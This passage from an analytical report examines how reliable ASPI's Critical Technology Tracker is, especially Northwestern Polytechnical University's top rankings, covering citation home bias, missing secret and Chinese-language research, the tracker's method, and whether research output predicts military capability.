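This cuts China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million and moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

A crude version of the same correction would shrink China's leads over the United States in the tracker by almost a third, since (1 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.159) = 0.69. The table applies it to the August 2024 results and leaves the number of Chinese institutions in each top ten unchanged.

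| Field | China's output relative to the US | After the correction | Monopoly risk before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, swarming and collaborative robots | 3.7 times | 2.6 times | High, then medium |
| Autonomous systems operation technology | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | Low, no change |
| Advanced robotics | 1.8 times | 1.2 times | Low, no change |
| Directed energy technologies | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | Medium, then low |
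| Hypersonic detection and tracking | 5.5 times | 3.8 times | High, no change |

China keeps its lead in all five fields, but two of the ratings fall. These figures are only a rough guide, because ASPI counts papers above a threshold, not citations, and the correction is an average across the sciences. The correction is probably too harsh for hypersonic detection. If China published 70% of the papers in a field, the benchmark share of their citations coming from China would also be 70%, so the home bias could not exceed 30 points.

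It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists cite each other too much or foreigners cite them too little. *Paper Tiger?*, by Qiu and colleagues, found that the reference lists in Chinese papers were no more home-biased than the average country's, which suggests that foreigners cite them too little. An earlier study of chemistry by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, supports this. It found that Chinese scientists' articles received 28% fewer citations from US researchers than other countries' articles did, even after careful controls for quality. If foreigners overlook good Chinese work, discounting Chinese citations would undervalue it further. However, *Paper Tiger?* also found that, in home-biased countries, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic, so some may have been favours.

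Home bias matters most when comparing NPU with American universities. NPU, Beihang and Tsinghua all draw on the same pool of Chinese citations, so a national bias would raise all three and roughly preserve their order. NPU's first place in hypersonic detection was mostly a win over Chinese rivals, so correcting for national bias probably wouldn't change it. Heavy citing within one university, or among a few laboratories with close ties, is a bigger threat to the result. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier nanotechnology research that found more citing within institutions in China than elsewhere. They suggest that their correction could work for institutions too, but they calculated it only for countries.

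ASPI excludes retracted papers, but citations from unreliable papers that nobody has retracted presumably still count. Neither ASPI nor Qiu and colleagues give figures for retractions or traded citations at NPU, so their work gives no reason to suspect NPU's rank in particular.

Citation counts can also understate the military importance of research. Gaida and colleagues describe a 2018 paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the design of a hypersonic vehicle. Chinese state television reportedly showed balloons carrying hypersonic models that year, and comments under a matching video linked the models' wings to the Academy's design. ASPI thinks balloon research probably contributed directly to developing nuclear-capable glide vehicles. By early 2023 the paper had 19 citations, which may have put it in the top 10% of its field but is a modest total for a design that someone may have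 built and tested.

### Missing languages and secret research

The tracker contains few papers in Chinese, and almost none of them count towards a rank. In the 2024 data, Chinese-language papers made up 0.76% of all papers but only about 0.02% of the high-impact ones. About one in 400 Chinese-language papers qualified as high-impact, compared with one in ten papers overall.

Gaida and colleagues think the tracker's limited coverage of Chinese-language journals understates China's research only slightly. Researchers at China's most prestigious universities prefer international journals, and Chinese researchers can earn large bonuses for publishing in the best ones. But Xi Jinping has called on scientists to publish their best work in China, where about 93% of science and engineering journals were in Chinese as of 2021. NPU probably loses some credit relative to American universities as a result,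 but it should lose less relative to Beihang or Tsinghua, whose researchers face the same choice of journals.

The absence of secret research is a more serious gap for a defence university. ASPI says it cannot estimate how much classified work exists or how good it is. The omission may also affect China and the United States differently. American research peaked earlier than China's in some sensitive technologies, so Wong Leung and colleagues suspect that the United States moved work into classified programmes and company laboratories earlier. They name directed energy and autonomous systems among the likely cases. The tracker would then show an American decline even if the research had continued in secret.

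The ranking counts only published research. If NPU and an American laboratory each produced 50 excellent studies, but NPU published 35 and the laboratory published 20, NPU would appear to be 75% ahead when the two were equal. The ranking could also understate NPU's position if NPU withheld more of its work, and Wong Leung and colleagues expect China to move sensitive research out of public view too.

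NPU's open papers are probably an unrepresentative sample of its research. Some of its defence work appears in ordinary journals, but the university presumably holds back the studies closest to a working weapon, so the public record overrepresents theory and civilian uses. Beihang spends a larger share of its research money on defence than the Seven Sons average, so secrecy may hide slightly more of its work.

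The ranking also leaves out research that companies don't publish. Chinese companies rank low even in fields that China dominates. The Aero Engine Corporation of China, the top Chinese company in aircraft engines, ranked 22nd in 2024. Huawei, the top Chinese company in advanced radio communications, ranked 58th. Engineers at NPU's drone company, Aisheng, could develop a successful aircraft without raising the university's score.

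### Unpublished search terms and large institutions

ASPI withholds its search terms to prevent manipulation, which is a real but limited risk. A university could add the right keywords to its abstracts, but the papers would still need enough citations to reach the top 10%. Without the search terms, outsiders cannot check which NPU papers ASPI counted, or whether a slightly different query would have put another university first.

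ASPI's own totals show that the boundaries of a field can change. The 2023 edition counted 4,412 high-impact papers on autonomous systems from 2018 to 2022. In the 2024 data, no year has more than 845, so the same five years can contain at most 4,225. At least 187 papers were no longer counted, either because the query changed or because ASPI removed duplicate and retracted records. In a field as small as hypersonic detection, losing about 19 papers could change the leader.

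Gaida and colleagues hoped that debate would focus on overall trends, not on the merits of different methods. That is reasonable for a national lead as large as China's in hypersonic detection, but it doesn't help with a single university's rank, which can depend on a handful of papers. ASPI could answer much of the criticism, without publishing its queries, by letting an independent auditor rerun a few rankings.

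The tracker also favors large universities. In a hypothetical example, University A publishes 300 papers in a field and receives 36 high-impact credits, while University B publishes 60 and receives 15. University A ranks higher, although only 12% of its output was high-impact, compared with 25% of University B's. The H-index has the same problem, because a larger university has more chances to produce well-cited papers.

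Countries can rank very differently by total citations and by citations per paper. In the leading journals that Qiu and colleagues studied, China came second by total citations but 14th by citations per paper, with 39.7 against 71.4 for the United States. After the correction for home bias, it fell to 20th. ASPI's free publications contain no comparable figure for NPU. NPU's total suits a reader who wants to know where research on a technology is concentrated, but a foreign university choosing a research partner would learn more from the proportion of NPU's papers that are good.

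### From papers to machines

ASPI's article on the 2026 update says the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research, which points to its future level in a technology, not its current one. Gaida and colleagues add that manufacturing jet engines takes different skills from researching them, as well as unwritten know-how. One of their reviewers asked whether someone who folds paper well but can't yet make decent paper is really good at origami.

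Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips but ranked only seventh in chip research in 2024. It had ranked third for 2003–2007, so Wong Leung and colleagues partly attribute its present industry to earlier research. On that view, a country may wait a decade or more for highly ranked research to produce anything, and may have an established industry despite a low rank.

NPU's best-documented rank is in hypersonic detection. Wong Leung and colleagues include this field in a group of military technologies in which they consider the United States more advanced than China, even though China leads in papers. They think China's papers on some of these technologies reflect an effort to catch up. NPU could therefore lead the world in open research on tracking hypersonic vehicles even if China's tracking systems are less advanced than America's.

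The evidence for NPU's practical ability in drones is stronger than the evidence for its rank. NPU was already supplying drones to the Chinese military through Aisheng, whose largest customer was the military. But Beihang holds the published first places in drone research, so anyone relying on those would have overlooked NPU. The sales alone don't establish how good the aircraft were, or whether NPU's academic papers had contributed to them.

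Companies also do work that a ranking of universities is likely to miss. *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) examines products that Chinese drone companies advertise, including a 100-kilometre data link and radar-absorbing coatings for very high temperatures, neither of which an ordinary civilian customer is likely to need. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation claims that one person can control its swarm of 96 drones, and its engineers told state media that the drones can complete a mission together without a signal. Hosford does not mention NPU, and these are the company's own claims, but they describe what a specific machine can supposedly do, which a publication rank does not show.

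Some cases support ASPI's idea that research strength can give early warning of future capability. Iran ranked fourth in drone research for 2011–2015, and Russia later used Iranian drones in its invasion of Ukraine. China's rise in battery research came before its dominance of battery manufacturing. But ASPI picked both examples after the outcome was known, and both concern countries rather than universities. A country can combine one university's research with another's engineers and a third party's factory, so its research strength is a better guide to future production than any single university's.

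Despite its strength in research, China still relied on other countries for key components, analysts told VOA after the 2024 update. Marina Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, argued that research and innovation proceed separately in China, unlike in the United States. Zhang also wrote that American technology giants still dominated both in fields such as artificial intelligence. That claim dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the balance today.

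Patents are closer to products than papers are. Wong Leung and colleagues compared the two only for chips and aircraft engines, and in engines China took the lead in patents about a decade after it took the lead in papers. But companies sometimes patent trivial ideas to gain an advantage, or keep their best ones secret because a patent would disclose them. ASPI also credited the patents to countries, so the comparison doesn't cover NPU. Composite indexes, such as the one from Harvard University's Belfer Center, combine several kinds of evidence but rank only countries.

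### The "China threat" charge

Chinese media have criticised ASPI's motives more than its figures. When the tracker appeared in 2023, the state-run newspaper China Daily called China's technological progress praiseworthy but accused ASPI of wanting to spread the "China threat" theory instead of assessing that progress objectively. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators repeated the charge after the December 2025 update. A columnist at the news site Guancha said ASPI was exaggerating China's lead to push the AUKUS countries towards closer military cooperation with Japan and South Korea.

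Another commentator, writing under a pen name, claimed that about 57% of ASPI's funding came from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. In the quoted remarks, the commentator cites only "public information", so the percentage is unreliable. The broader concern about funders is reasonable, since the US and Australian governments have both helped pay for the tracker.

A funder's interests could influence which technologies ASPI tracks, how it words its secret queries and which labels it uses, such as "monopoly risk". The choice of technologies clearly affected NPU. Both of its first places in 2023 came from the AUKUS list, and an aerospace university would have been unlikely to lead a list of medical technologies. The selection makes NPU more prominent in ASPI's publications, but it is not evidence that either first place is wrong.

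Zhang's criticism of ASPI's policy advice does not dispute the tracker's figures either. Zhang warned that the recommendations could unintentionally help to split the international research community at a time when joint papers by American and Chinese scientists were already declining.

The best check on ASPI's numbers comes from Qiu and colleagues, who have no stake in its argument. They think citation rankings overstate China's scientific standing, but in their own data China's share of articles in leading journals rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 41.6% in 2021 in engineering, and from 2.4% to 42.5% in computer science. The 2021 shares are close to the 38.4% that ASPI gives China in drones, and they don't depend on ASPI's queries. This report found no similar outside check for NPU's rank in any technology.
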